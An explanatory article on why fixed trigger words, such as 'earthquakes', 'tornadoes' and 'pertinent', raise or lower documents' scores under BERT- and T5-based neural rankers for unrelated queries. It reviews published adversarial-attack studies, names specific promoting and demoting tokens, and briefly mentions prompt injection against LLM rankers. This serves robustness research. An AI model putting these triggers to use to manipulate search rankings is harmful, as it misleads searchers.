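# Why fixed trigger words can raise a document's rank for unrelated queries in neural search

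## What is a neural ranker, and what would it mean to fool it for any query?

A neural ranker is a trained neural network that takes a search query and a document and gives the pair a relevance score. A search system computes this score for many documents and lists them from highest to lowest. Neural rankers are far better than the keyword formulas that came before them. But Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022) reported in *BERT Rankers are Brittle* that adding a few fixed words to a document could move it a long way up or down the list for a whole set of queries on different subjects.

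That is odd because of what the score is supposed to measure. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey of the field, defines relevance as a relation between a text and a particular information need. No text is relevant in itself, then: a page about yoga in a chair is just right for one searcher and useless to the next. The survey adds that relevance is a matter of opinion, and that when two people judge the same results, a commonly cited figure for their agreement is 60% overlap. But it is always an opinion about a text and a need together. ("Document" in this literature means whatever unit the system ranks, very often a single paragraph, which researchers also call a passage.)

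### From a query to a ranked list

A collection can hold millions of documents, and running a large network over each one for every query would take far too long. Most systems therefore work in two stages. A fast method first picks out perhaps a thousand candidates, and the large network then puts them in order.

The usual fast method is BM25, a keyword formula from the 1990s. It looks for exact occurrences of the query's words in a document and adds to the document's score for each word it finds, so a word that is not in the query contributes nothing. Some systems use a dense retriever instead, or as well. This model turns the query and each document into vectors and scores the document by how similar the two vectors are, usually using their inner product. It is fast because it can compute the document vectors before anyone types a query. A system could stop there and show the user the results.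 In *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track*, Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025) mention simplicity and speed as the attractions of using dense retrieval alone, though they had not found the teams that tried it to be very successful.

The more computationally intensive method is normally a cross-encoder, a ranker that takes the query and document together as one input and outputs one score. *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019) set the pattern for most later cross-encoders. It built its ranker from BERT, a Google language model already trained on large amounts of unlabelled text.

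*Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) uses the example query "can you do yoga from a chair", for which the top result is a passage that begins "10 Yoga Poses You Can Do in a Chair". Suppose that BM25 has put this passage among the candidates, which is likely given the words it shares with the query. The system now joins the two texts into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sequence starts with a special marker, followed by the query, a separator and the passage. Nogueira and Cho cut the query at 64 tokens and trim the passage until the whole sequence fits into 512.

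Each token enters the network as the sum of three vectors: one for the token itself, one for the text it belongs to (query or passage), and one for its position in the sequence. The sequence then passes through a stack of layers. In every layer each token's vector takes in information from the others, so that the vector for "chair" in the passage comes to reflect the "chair" in the query. After the last layer the ranker uses only the vector of the marker at the front, which by then can carry information from the entire input. *CoRT* (2020), a paper on combining rankers of different kinds, writes out the last step:

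$$\zeta(q,p) = \sigma\big(W'\phi(q,p) + b'\big)$$

The marker's vector for query *q* and passage *p* is φ(*q*, *p*). The learned weights *W′* and *b′* reduce it to one number, and the sigmoid function σ maps that number to a value between 0 and 1, which can serve as an estimate of the probability that the passage is relevant. σ preserves order, so a system can also rank by the raw value, and many papers print raw values. In the list that Anand and colleagues show for the yoga query, the top passage scores 9.37, the second 9.34 and the fifth 9.29. Scores at the top of a list can be very close, so a small increase in one document's score may move it past several others. The other scores don't change in response, because the cross-encoder scores each passage separately.

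Nogueira and Cho trained their ranker on pairs with the label relevant or non-relevant, by minimising

$$L = -\sum_{j \in \text{pos}} \log(s_j) \;-\; \sum_{j \in \text{neg}} \log(1 - s_j)$$

where *s<sub>j</sub>* is the score of pair *j*. The loss is small when relevant passages score near 1 and the others near 0. It has no term for how the network arrives at those scores, and in particular none that obliges it to compare the passage with the query.

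Nogueira and Cho measured the method by mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if the first relevant passage is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second, and so on down to tenth place, and 0 if no relevant passage is in the top ten. These scores are then averaged over all queries. On a scale of 0 to 100, the larger BERT ranker scored 36.5 on their development queries, more than double BM25's 16.7.

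A second design turns up constantly in this literature. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2020), in *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, started from T5, a language model that generates text, and later papers call the resulting ranker monoT5. Its input is a little form: the word "Query:" and the query, the word "Document:" and the document, and finally "Relevant:". In training, the model learns to continue with "true" or "false". To get a score, the system ignores the rest of the vocabulary and compares the raw values, *z*, that the model assigns to those two words:

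$$s(q,d) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{true}}}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}} + e^{z_{\text{false}}}}$$

So monoT5 ranks documents by the probability of the word "true". With enough training data, that word is just a name for whatever function the model has learned from the labels. When Nogueira and colleagues trained the model on all the data to answer "apple" for relevant documents and "orange" for the rest, it ranked about as well as it did with "true" and "false" (a mean reciprocal rank of .358, against .355). "True" and "false" had an advantage only when training examples were scarce. *Semantic Search for Information Retrieval* (2025), a more recent survey, notes that the same method also works with larger versions of T5 and with other large language models.

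### What the rankers learn from, and how researchers grade them

Most of these rankers were trained on MS MARCO, Microsoft's collection of real Bing queries. The passage version has 8.8 million passages, about 503,000 training queries and 533,000 relevance labels, so on average barely more than one passage per query is labeled relevant. For each query, paid workers saw at most ten passages from Bing and marked the ones they used to answer it.

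One label per query is thin material for an exam, because a ranker that puts a different but equally good passage first gets no credit for it. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organises, therefore ran a Deep Learning track from 2019 to 2023 with far more thorough judgments on far fewer queries. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track*, describe a passage test set of 43 queries; the set in *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (2021) has 54. Assessors gave each passage one of four grades:

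- 3, perfectly relevant: the passage is about the query and contains the exact answer.
- 2, highly relevant: some answer is there, but unclear or buried in other material.
- 1, related: the passage is on the topic but does not answer the query.
- 0, irrelevant.

The main measure is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and takes account of the first ten results only. In the form that *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* gives, one first computes

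$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{2^{r_i} - 1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the grade of the passage at rank *i*. The numerator makes a grade of 3 worth 7 points, a grade of 2 worth 3 and a grade of 1 worth 1. The denominator shrinks the points as the passage sits further down. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives nDCG.

If a query has just three useful passages, with grades 3, 2 and 1, their ideal order gives a total of 7 + 1.89 + 0.5 = 9.39. If an irrelevant passage takes first place and pushes each of them down by one, the total falls to 4.42 + 1.5 + 0.43 = 6.35, and nDCG@10 drops by about a third, from 1 to 0.68.

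On the 2019 passage task, plain BM25 scored 0.506 and the best run with BERT scored 0.765. Craswell and colleagues report that by the track's last year, runs that prompted a large language model somewhere in the pipeline had overtaken BERT-style rankers. These figures are good evidence that neural rankers order ordinary text well, but weaker evidence about why they do. The test passages come from ordinary web pages, and nobody altered them to mislead the ranker. A ranker that relies partly on a cue correlated with relevance loses nothing in nDCG@10 as long as the correlation holds.

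### Triggers, and where the idea came from

A trigger is a fixed token sequence that, added to documents, shifts their scores in one direction for many different queries. If *s*(*q*, *d*) is the ranker's score and *d* ⊕ *t* is document *d* with the sequence *t* added, the trigger effect is the average change over queries and documents:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q,d}\big[\,s(q,\, d \oplus t) - s(q,d)\,\big]$$

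The definition requires a sequence to raise scores across many queries because a sequence could raise the average score by greatly increasing scores for one query in a hundred and doing nothing for the others.

A change tailored to one query is much less surprising than a trigger that works for any query. If someone pastes "can you do yoga from a chair" into a page about mortgages, the page's score for that query will probably rise. It would rise under BM25 too, since the page now contains the words the searcher typed. The page may be spam, but the ranker is still responding to a match. Someone who adds a trigger doesn't need to know the query. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction between "local" attacks, which they compute separately for each query, and "global" attacks, which use one sequence for the entire set of queries.

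The idea came from outside search. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short sequences that would push a language-processing model towards a chosen output whatever text they were added to, and found them for several kinds of model. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

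Wallace and colleagues' most useful example for understanding rankers is natural language inference, in which a model classifies whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. They used SNLI, a large dataset of such pairs. Adding the single word "nobody" to the start of the hypothesis reduced three models' accuracy on entailment pairs from around 90% to 0.5% or less, even though the researchers had used only two of the models to find the word. One model classified 99.43% of those pairs as contradictions.

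As it happens, other researchers had already found something wrong with SNLI. Annotators wrote its hypotheses to order, one for each label, and they fell into habits: "nobody" is an easy way to contradict a picture with people in it. Certain words in the hypothesis therefore predict the label without any help from the premise, and researchers call such leftovers annotation artefacts. To see whether the triggers were artefacts, Wallace and colleagues ranked every hypothesis word by its pointwise mutual information with each label,

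$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(c \mid w)}{p(c)}$$

where *p*(*c*) is how common the label *c* is overall and *p*(*c* | *w*) how common it is where the word *w* occurs. The value is high when a word and a label turn up together more often than chance would have it. "Nobody" came first of all words for contradiction, and all ten of the contradiction triggers they list lie above the 97th percentile. The fit is looser for the other labels ("adoptive", a trigger for the neutral label, is only at the 27th). A resemblance of this kind might still be a by-product of something else, so the reverse test is the more convincing one. They took words with high mutual information straight from the data and tried them as triggers. "No", "tv" and "naked" brought one model's accuracy on entailment pairs down to between 1% and 4%.

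Inference resembles ranking in that the right answer depends on how two texts relate, yet a word in one of the texts settled the inference model's answer. The obvious first explanation to test for rankers is therefore the one that held for SNLI. Some words may correlate with the label "relevant" in the training data regardless of the query, and the ranker may have learned to reward them.

Simple word associations may not be the whole explanation. Wallace and colleagues ran the same check on models for SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset in which the model must find the answer to a question in a paragraph. Triggers they assembled from high-scoring words did only slightly better than inserting the false answer by itself, and the successful triggers included words that never occur near answers of the relevant type. They concluded that word associations could not fully account for these triggers.

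SNLI also offers a reason to expect that rankers would be hard to fool. The triggers largely failed to make models predict entailment. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models treat heavy overlap in wording between premise and hypothesis as a sign of entailment, and a fixed word chosen without reference to a particular pair cannot increase that overlap. A ranker should also look for overlap between two texts, in wording or in meaning. *Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking* (Qiao, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) describes BERT as a strong matching model that works through the interaction of the two texts. According to Anand and colleagues, experiments that deleted one word at a time from a document partly support this description, since the score depended on a few words, which were often also in the query.

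Adding a trigger, which is a fixed string of words, to the yoga passage raises a neural ranker's score for queries about chairs, mortgage rates and the boiling point of water, even though these have nothing in common with the trigger or with one another. If the score measured only how well the passage matched the query, the string could help with a query it happened to be about. For other queries, it should do nothing or lower the score slightly by diluting the text. BM25 behaves this way, because a word outside the query adds nothing to the score and the extra length reduces it a little.

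## Which fixed words move documents, and by how much?

Wang and colleagues trained two cross-encoders built from BERT-base, the smaller of BERT's two standard sizes. They trained one on MS MARCO passages and the other on ClueWeb09, a large crawl of web pages from 2009. ClueWeb09 documents are typically longer than BERT's 512-token limit, so the second ranker processes only the beginning of most pages. They trained both rankers pairwise, to maximize the margin between the scores of a relevant document and a non-relevant one.

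Wang and colleagues then took 200 queries for the ClueWeb09 ranker and 1,200 for the MS MARCO ranker (1,000 from the MS MARCO development set and 200 from the TREC Deep Learning test set). Each query had 100 candidate documents. They treated the ranker's top 50 as relevant and the rest as non-relevant. These labels don't use assessors' grades, so a document at rank 60 may well have been a decent answer. For each query, they drew ten documents at random from each half and tried to push the high-ranked ones down and the low-ranked ones up by adding three tokens to the start of an MS MARCO passage or five to the start of a ClueWeb09 document.

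The researchers tried local tokens, chosen anew for each query (the per-query condition), and one global trigger for each collection (the workload-wide condition). In both conditions, a search using the ranker's gradients picked tokens from BERT's entire vocabulary for their effect on rank, not their meaning. As a control, they added the same number of random tokens.

### How far the documents moved

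The measure is the normalised rank shift, the distance a document moved as a share of the distance it could have moved:

$$\text{NRS} = \frac{|\pi(d) - \pi(d')|}{100 - \pi(d)}$$

Here π(*d*) is the document's rank before the change and π(*d′*) is its rank afterwards. A document at rank 10 can fall at most 90 places, so a fall of 45 places gives 0.5. The denominator makes sense only for demotion, because the formula as printed would give 8 for a document that climbed from rank 90 to rank 10. Wang and colleagues report only values below 1, so for promotion they presumably divided by the number of places above the document.

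| Collection and direction | Same tokens for all queries (workload-wide) | New tokens for each query (per-query) |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, promotion, 3 tokens | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| MS MARCO, demotion, 3 tokens | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| ClueWeb09, promotion, 5 tokens | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| ClueWeb09, demotion, 5 tokens | 0.84 | 0.86 |

On MS MARCO, a shift of 0.89 moves a passage at rank 75 up 66 of the 74 places above it, to rank 9. The three words that cause this shift are the same for all 1,200 queries. On ClueWeb09, the workload-wide shift of 0.63 would move a document from rank 75 to about rank 28.

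The paper's strongest claims are about the per-query condition. Wang and colleagues write that three words are enough, on average, to lift a passage from below rank 50 into the top three, and to drop a high-ranked one to between 94 and 100. Those results fit the per-query values of 0.97 and 0.94. The workload-wide tokens would move a passage from rank 25 to about 86. Wang and colleagues also tested one to twenty tokens on ClueWeb09. One token gave a shift of 46 (apparently a percentage of the possible distance), seven gave more than 90%, and the gains became small after five. They don't name the condition for this test, but it looks like the per-query one again, since five workload-wide tokens reached only 63% in one direction.

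The workload-wide tokens must have promoted most MS MARCO passages by more than half of their possible distance. No shift can exceed 1, and the average was 0.89, so at most 22% of the passages can have moved half that distance or less. The ClueWeb09 promotion result is less conclusive, because an average of 0.63 would still be possible if nearly three quarters of the documents had moved only halfway.

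The comparison with random tokens is harder to judge, because Wang and colleagues plot those results without printing the values. They say that the chosen tokens caused significant shifts by comparison. The measure also ignores direction, so a random word that lowers a document's rank counts the same as one that raises it. The random baseline therefore doesn't show how far random words promote documents. Downward moves can't explain the large values in the table, though, because a passage at rank 75 has only 25 places below it.

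Two more cautions apply to the whole table. Wang and colleagues don't report testing the finished sets on new queries, so the tokens may suit these queries a little better than new ones, though three words can't be fitted very closely to 1,200 queries. They also report ranks, but the trigger effect is a change in score, and a small change in score can produce a large jump in rank.

They thought that MS MARCO passages moved further because the passages are shorter, so three extra words make up more of the text. That fits three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, workload-wide demotion, ClueWeb09 documents moved slightly further (0.84 against 0.81), but they received five tokens and the passages three.

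### "Acceptable" and other words that lower the score

Wang and colleagues listed the five tokens that their search chose for demoting the top document of each of 40 ClueWeb09 queries, to check their expectation that queries on very different subjects would share few tokens. "Acceptable" is in 19 of the 40 lists, including those for "mayo clinic", "neil young" and "lymphoma in dogs". The search ran separately for each query and could have chosen any token in the vocabulary, so this overlap is strong evidence that the ranker penalizes the word itself. "Acceptable" is also in the workload-wide set for demotion. "Competition" and "rayon" recur across the per-query lists too.

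Wang and colleagues also tested positions other than the very front of the document. They repeated the search, replacing the five tokens to which the score was most sensitive, wherever those were. "Acceptable" came up again, and they conclude that its negative effect holds in any position. This result is weaker, though, because the word is in 7 of the 40 lists, compared with 19 in the earlier search. One reason may be that a replacement also deletes a word that mattered, so the choice of the new word makes less difference.

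A further test is simple and, I'd say, would be the most informative one in the paper if it had a counterpart for promotion.

They took the five demoting tokens that occurred most often across the per-query lists and added them to all the top-ranked documents. The documents fell by 83 places on average, compared with 79 for the workload-wide set. (Documents spread evenly over ranks 1 to 50 could fall only 74.5 places on average, so both figures must refer to documents near the top of the list, unless they are percentages.) Tokens found for one query at a time therefore worked on other queries too, without being optimised as a group. The workload-wide search also missed a better set, so the workload-wide values in the table are probably somewhat lower than the best that a fixed set could achieve.

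It is unclear what these words have in common. The lists contain British spellings ("favour", "programme", "realised") and local government terms ("constituency", "townland", and "gmina", a Polish municipality), but Wang and colleagues saw no prominent topics in them.

### Earthquakes, childbirth and Wikipedia

Demotion is less puzzling than promotion, because junk at the front of a good document might lower its score under any method. To promote a document, the added words have to make the ranker score it as more relevant, and the natural way to do this is to use words from the query. About half of the per-query promoting tokens were query words, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign that their search was working properly.

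The other half contains the favoured tokens, which raise a score for many queries that do not ask about them. "Tornadoes" and "hurricane" were the most popular. The workload-wide set was "hinduism" (misspelt in the paper), "earthquakes", "childbirth", "tornadoes" and "Wikipedia". Since it has five tokens, it must be the ClueWeb09 set, which has a shift of 0.63. Wang and colleagues do not list the three words behind the 0.89 shift on MS MARCO.

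The five words must also have raised documents for queries that have nothing to do with disasters, religion or childbirth. Wang and colleagues went through the 200 ClueWeb09 queries by hand and found 8 related to nature, 14 to ethnicity and around 24 to diseases, for a total of about 46, or 23%. Even if the five words moved documents the full possible distance for all of these queries, the other 154 would still need an average shift of 0.52 to bring the overall average to 0.63.

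### Rare words that do not predict the label

Wang and colleagues found that the recurring promoting words, such as "tornadoes", are not frequent in the corpus and do not have high mutual information with the relevance label. They therefore do not work as "nobody" did in SNLI, where the word was frequent in the training data and appeared mostly with one label.

This is perhaps the most interesting finding in the paper, and it takes up one sentence. Wang and colleagues give no values and leave the reason for the recurrence to future work. They also don't say which version of mutual information they used, and that affects how much the finding excludes. The pointwise version that Wallace and colleagues used looks only at the documents that contain the word. The ordinary version averages over all documents:

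$$I(W;R) = \sum_{w,\,r} p(w,r)\,\log_2 \frac{p(w,r)}{p(w)\,p(r)}$$

where *W* is whether the word is present and *R* is the label. Because of the averaging, a rare word always gets a low value, however well it predicts the label. Suppose that half of the training documents are relevant. A word that occurs in one document in 10,000, and only ever in relevant ones, has a mutual information of 0.0001 bits. A word that occurs in one document in five, and raises the chance of relevance merely from 50% to 55%, has about 0.0018 bits, eighteen times as much.

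The finding is evidence against these words being a common and reliable sign of relevance in the training data, whichever version Wang and colleagues used. If they used the pointwise version, it is also evidence against any simple correlation between the single word and the label, but if they used the ordinary one, "tornadoes" could still be a strong predictor in the few documents where it occurs.

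Even if a trigger word doesn't correlate with the relevance labels, the ranker could still have learned its preference from them, because it represents words with similar uses by similar vectors. "Tornadoes" may be rare, but words for disasters, diseases and religions are together much more common, as are the encyclopedia-like pages in which they appear. If such pages were relevant more often than others, a ranker could learn to score them higher, and a word that strongly suggests this type of page would then raise a document's score. Comparing single-word counts with the labels would not reveal this effect, nor would it reveal a word that predicts relevance only when the text has some other feature.

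Another possibility is that the training data had little to do with it. No training document opened with "hinduism earthquakes childbirth tornadoes Wikipedia", and the training loss doesn't determine how the ranker should score one that does, so its score is an extrapolation. Wang and colleagues remark that it is unsurprising for some tokens to always produce a particular output in a network with so many dimensions and such a large vocabulary. Searching the whole vocabulary is a good way to find them. If the words are accidents, the list should look arbitrary. The demoting words do look rather arbitrary, but the promoting words are much more closely related (two natural disasters, a religion, a medical event), which is a reason to think they have a more systematic cause.

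### Did the preference come from BERT or from the search data?

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the preference comes either from BERT's pretraining on general text, before any training on relevance labels, or from the ranking datasets, which may favour certain topics.

As evidence, the researchers mapped the promoting tokens. They took the per-query tokens that occurred at least twice, reduced their vectors to two dimensions, and looked for topics. Words related to nature, religion, ethnicity and medicine appeared for both datasets. The two rankers started as the same BERT model and were then trained on different data, so what they have in common may come from that original model. The MS MARCO ranker strongly favored medical words, while religion and nature were slightly ahead for ClueWeb09. This difference should come from the datasets.

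Neither half of this argument is very strong. Shared topics don't have to come from pretraining, because both datasets consist of web pages and search-engine questions and may be biased toward the same topics. Wang and colleagues cite a hand count of ClueWeb09 queries as evidence of dataset bias, but it only partly fits. About three times as many queries were about diseases as about nature, yet nature was more prominent among the tokens. Wang and colleagues point out that some queries about cities or hotels also retrieved documents related to nature and religion, which may explain some of the difference.

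A bigger problem with the map is that it shows per-query tokens, and about half of the promoting ones are words from the query. If several queries are about diseases, the search will pick disease names for them, and a medical cluster will appear on the map even if the ranker doesn't favour medical words in general. The workload-wide set is better evidence of which tokens the ranker favours, because those five words had to work for all the queries at once.

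Separating the two hypotheses would require training rankers from differently pretrained models on the same search data and checking whether the favoured words change. Wang and colleagues used a single pretrained model throughout, so their results can't show which hypothesis is right.

### Words that people chose by hand

The tokens so far all came from a search with full access to the ranker. In *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) instead used hand-picked words, mainly variations on "relevant". They mainly targeted rankers like monoT5, whose input includes the word "Relevant:", but they also tested the words on a cross-encoder built from Electra, a close relative of BERT. This cross-encoder is an encoder-only model, which reads text but doesn't generate any. Its input contains only the query and the passage, with no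 prompt words for an added word to imitate.

The words worked there too. Parry and colleagues changed one passage at a time among the top 1,000 BM25 results for each query in the 2019 and 2020 TREC test sets.

| Added word | Average places gained, 2019 | Average places gained, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| pertinent | 30 | 28 |
| significant | 27 | 29 |
| important | 26 | 28 |
| relevancy | 28 | 31 |
| relevant: | 7 | 5 |
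| related | −4 | −5 |

For the first four words, between 68% and 79% of the passages moved up. These are best cases, since Parry and colleagues tried one to five copies of each word in several positions and report the setting that worked best, which for these four words always used five copies. A rise of thirty places among 1,000 candidates is also far smaller than the movements Wang and colleagues measured among 100. But "important" was chosen without searching the vocabulary, and it raised passages about as much as "pertinent", which is closer in meaning to "relevant". "Related" is also close in meaning, yet even its best setting lowered passages' ranks. The ClueWeb09 ranker heavily penalised "acceptable", although the word is mildly positive. The effect therefore depends on the particular word, and its dictionary meaning is a poor guide.

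### Later measurements, and what nobody has tested

Wang and colleagues released their code, but as of October 2026 no independent rerun of the workload-wide test appears to have been published. Research on attacks has largely addressed other questions. *Led to Mislead* (May 2026) separates attacks that promote a document for one given query from attacks that work across queries, and takes its examples of the latter from dense retrieval. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that text inserted into a document can still change the output of rankers built on large language models, but that text consists of instructions to the model rather than favoured words.

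The nearest recent measurement is by Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *One Word is Enough*. They added a single word to documents among the top 100 BM25 results. For each query, they chose the word whose vector was closest to the average of the query's word vectors. Adding the word at the start raised a document's rank under a BERT ranker by an average of 8.2 places on the 2019 TREC queries, where about 57% of documents moved up, and by 4.2 places on the 2020 queries, where about 44% did.

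This does not replicate the trigger result, because the word changes with the query, but it gives a sense of scale. Adding a word central to the query's topic raised a document four to eight places, while adding five fixed words about subjects such as earthquakes and childbirth raised one roughly 47 places on ClueWeb09. The comparison is rough because it sets one word against five, in different collections. Karmakar and colleagues also picked their word by a formula that ignores the ranker, whereas Wang and colleagues searched for the words that moved the ranker most. Karmakar and colleagues found that documents between about rank 40 and rank 80 were the easiest to promote. Many of the documents that Wang and colleagues promoted started in that range, so their averages may be higher than they would be for documents from further down a longer list.

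All these tests of fixed words used old rankers. BERT-base dates from 2018, and it is unknown whether "tornadoes" would raise a document's rank with a current ranker.

Every document that Wang and colleagues altered was already among the 100 candidates for its query, so it very probably shared words with the query, or at least a subject. They did not test their five words on a clearly unrelated document, such as the yoga passage scored for a query about mortgage rates. Favoured tokens may lift a document only when it already partly matches the query. *Drowning in Documents* (Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) reported that rerankers can give high scores to documents that have no overlap with the query in words or meaning, which suggests that a match is not always necessary. However, the paper did not test triggers, and its July 2025 revision dropped the statement from the abstract.

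## How can one change to a document raise its score for unrelated queries?

The simplest way for five fixed words to help a document with 200 different queries is for part of the score to belong to the document alone. Anything that raises this part raises the score for every query at once. To see how large the part is, one can take a set of queries and a set of documents, score every pair, and write each score as a sum:

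$$s(q,d) = \mu + \alpha_q + \beta_d + \gamma_{qd}$$

Here μ is the average of all the scores. The query effect α<sub>q</sub> is the average score for query *q* minus μ, and the document effect β<sub>d</sub> is the average score for document *d* over all the queries minus μ. The interaction γ<sub>qd</sub> is what remains of the score after subtracting the other three terms. It averages to zero over the queries for each document and over the documents for each query.

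Suppose a ranker gives these scores, which are invented:

| Query | Yoga passage | Mortgage page | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| can you do yoga from a chair | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| current mortgage rates | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

The overall mean is 5. The query effects are +1 and −1, and the document effects are +0.5 for the yoga passage and −0.5 for the mortgage page. The interaction is +2.5 when the document suits the query and −2.5 when it doesn't.

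A search system only ever compares documents for the same query, so what matters is the difference between two scores in the same row:

$$s(q,d_1) - s(q,d_2) = (\beta_{d_1} - \beta_{d_2}) + (\gamma_{qd_1} - \gamma_{qd_2})$$

The overall mean and the query effect have dropped out because they are the same for every document scored against a given query, so they can't change the ranking. The document effects give the yoga passage a one-point lead for both queries, including the one about mortgages. The interaction adds five points to that lead for the first query and subtracts five for the second, so the yoga passage finishes 6 points ahead for the first query and 4 points behind for the second.

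Any ranker's scores can be split this way, so a large document effect does not show that the ranker scored the document independently of the query. In BM25, for example, a page that contains many words people often search for will have a high average score, even though the score comes entirely from matching query words. The figures also depend on which queries go into the average.

### What a trigger adds

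Adding a trigger *t* turns document *d* into *d* ⊕ *t*. Applying the same split to both versions and subtracting gives the change in score for one query:

$$\Delta_t(q,d) = (\beta_{d \oplus t} - \beta_d) + (\gamma_{q,\,d \oplus t} - \gamma_{qd})$$

The first bracket is the same for every query, while the second varies by query and averages to zero. A document's average score change over all queries therefore equals the change in its document effect. Averaging that over documents gives the trigger effect.

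Whether the document moves up the list depends on one more number, the gap between it and the document above. Take another invented example, in which a trigger adds a different amount for each of three queries:

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score added by the trigger | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Part common to all three queries | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Part that depends on the query | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
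| Gap to the next document | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Does the document overtake? | yes | yes | no |

The document moves up for the first two queries but not for the third. If the trigger had added its average of 2.0 for every query, the document would have moved up for all three, so the interaction kept it from moving up for the third. None of the three queries needs to be related to the trigger or to the other queries. Real score gaps can be much smaller than these. In the yoga list, a change of 0.1 unrelated to yoga would put the fifth passage on top.

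A trigger raises a document's rank only if most competing documents lack it. If every document contained the trigger and gained the same amount from it, the ranking would not change.

The way Wang and colleagues searched for their workload-wide tokens favours the common part of the change. For demotion they looked for the sequence that minimises the expected score over queries and documents,

$$\arg\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{q,d}\big[\,s(q,\, d \oplus t)\,\big]$$

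and promotion reverses the sign. The scores of the unaltered documents do not depend on *t*, so the sequence with the lowest average score is also the one with the most negative trigger effect. A token that adds ten points for one query and takes ten from another counts for nothing in this average. The per-query search minimises or maximises the score for a single query instead, so it can use both parts of the change, which fits with about half of its promoting tokens being query words. Wang and colleagues themselves put the weaker results of the workload-wide tokens down to a trade of effectiveness for generality.

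However, their average covers only documents that were already candidates for the query, so the search selects for an effect on those documents. That effect could be larger or smaller than the effect on documents in general.

### Why a perfect ranker would also look at the document alone

It would be natural to conclude that a good ranker has no document effects and that any it has are faults. Probability theory says otherwise. Let *R* be 1 if the document is relevant to the searcher and 0 if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives

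$$P(R{=}1 \mid q,d) = \frac{P(q \mid d, R{=}1)\,P(R{=}1 \mid d)}{P(q \mid d)}$$

and the same formula holds with *R* = 0 throughout. Dividing the first by the second cancels *P*(*q* | *d*), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(R{=}1 \mid q,d)}{P(R{=}0 \mid q,d)} = \log\frac{P(R{=}1 \mid d)}{P(R{=}0 \mid d)} + \log\frac{P(q \mid d, R{=}1)}{P(q \mid d, R{=}0)}$$

The left side is the log-odds that the document is relevant, and ranking by it is the same as ranking by the probability of relevance. The first term on the right is the document prior, which is the log-odds that the document is relevant before anyone types a query. The second term compares searchers whom the document would satisfy with those it wouldn't, and is positive when the first group is more likely to type this query. The equation is exact and requires no assumptions about language or search.

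*Statistical Language Models for Information Retrieval* (Zhai, 2008) gives a version of this derivation from Zhai's earlier work with Lafferty, and Zhai also interprets the first term as a prior of relevance. The derivation leads to a well-known keyword method if the prior is the same for all documents. But Zhai presents this as an assumption to make when we have no other information about the documents, such as which other pages link to them.

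The prior can matter a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two pages match a query equally well, so the ratio in the second term is 20 for both. One is a clear answer page with prior odds of 1 to 4, and the other is a page of menus and legal notices with prior odds of 1 to 99. The first page then has odds of 5 to 1, a probability of 83%, and the second has odds of 20 to 99, or about 17%. A ranker that did not assess the document separately from the query would score them equally.

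The raw output of a cross-encoder like Nogueira and Cho's, before the sigmoid, estimates the same log-odds. If these estimates were perfect, they would include the prior.

A perfect ranker's document effects would still not equal the priors, because the second term does not average to zero over queries. Most queries are unrelated to a given page, and each of those counts as evidence against it. This evidence is stronger against a narrow page, which suits only a few queries, than against a broad one, so the two pages would have different average scores even if their priors were the same. The document effect, which can be calculated from a model's scores, is therefore only a rough guide to how well the model has learned the prior.

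### Priors that search systems used openly

Older search systems kept the prior as a separate quantity that their designers chose and could inspect. Zhai's examples are the length of a page's URL, its recency, measures of its quality, and PageRank, which scores a page by the links to it. Some suited only certain searches; a preference for recent pages, for instance, helped with a particular set of queries about recent matters.

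The length of a page's web address was among the most successful cues. In *The Importance of Prior Probabilities for Entry Page Search*, Kraaij, Westerveld and Hiemstra studied searches for an organisation's home page, where a system that used only page content did badly. They tried page length, the number of incoming links and the form of the address as priors. The address was a good predictor because home pages tend to have short ones. With it, the system ranked over 70% of the home pages first and up to 89% in the top ten.

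Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, show where such a prior goes in a keyword formula. Their account of BM25 starts from the probability of relevance and makes one simplification after another. They drop a factor that depends only on the query because, like the query effect above, it can't change the order. They also assume that a word outside the query is no evidence for or against relevance. That assumption is the reason why "tornadoes" does nothing under BM25 for a query about yoga: the designers ruled it out in advance. They make the opposite assumption about features other than text, which they take to be informative whatever the query is. Each of these contributes a term of its own:

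$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sum_{\text{query words in } d} w_i \;+\; \sum_{j} \lambda_j V_j(f_j)$$

The first sum is the ordinary keyword score. In the second, *f<sub>j</sub>* is a feature of the document, *V<sub>j</sub>* turns its value into evidence of relevance, and λ<sub>j</sub> sets its weight. Robertson and Zaragoza say that a simple case, adding the logarithm of PageRank to a keyword score, may work well in practice. Choosing the function *V* takes some care, and *Relevance Weighting for Query Independent Evidence* (2005) offers a way to find its shape from training data.

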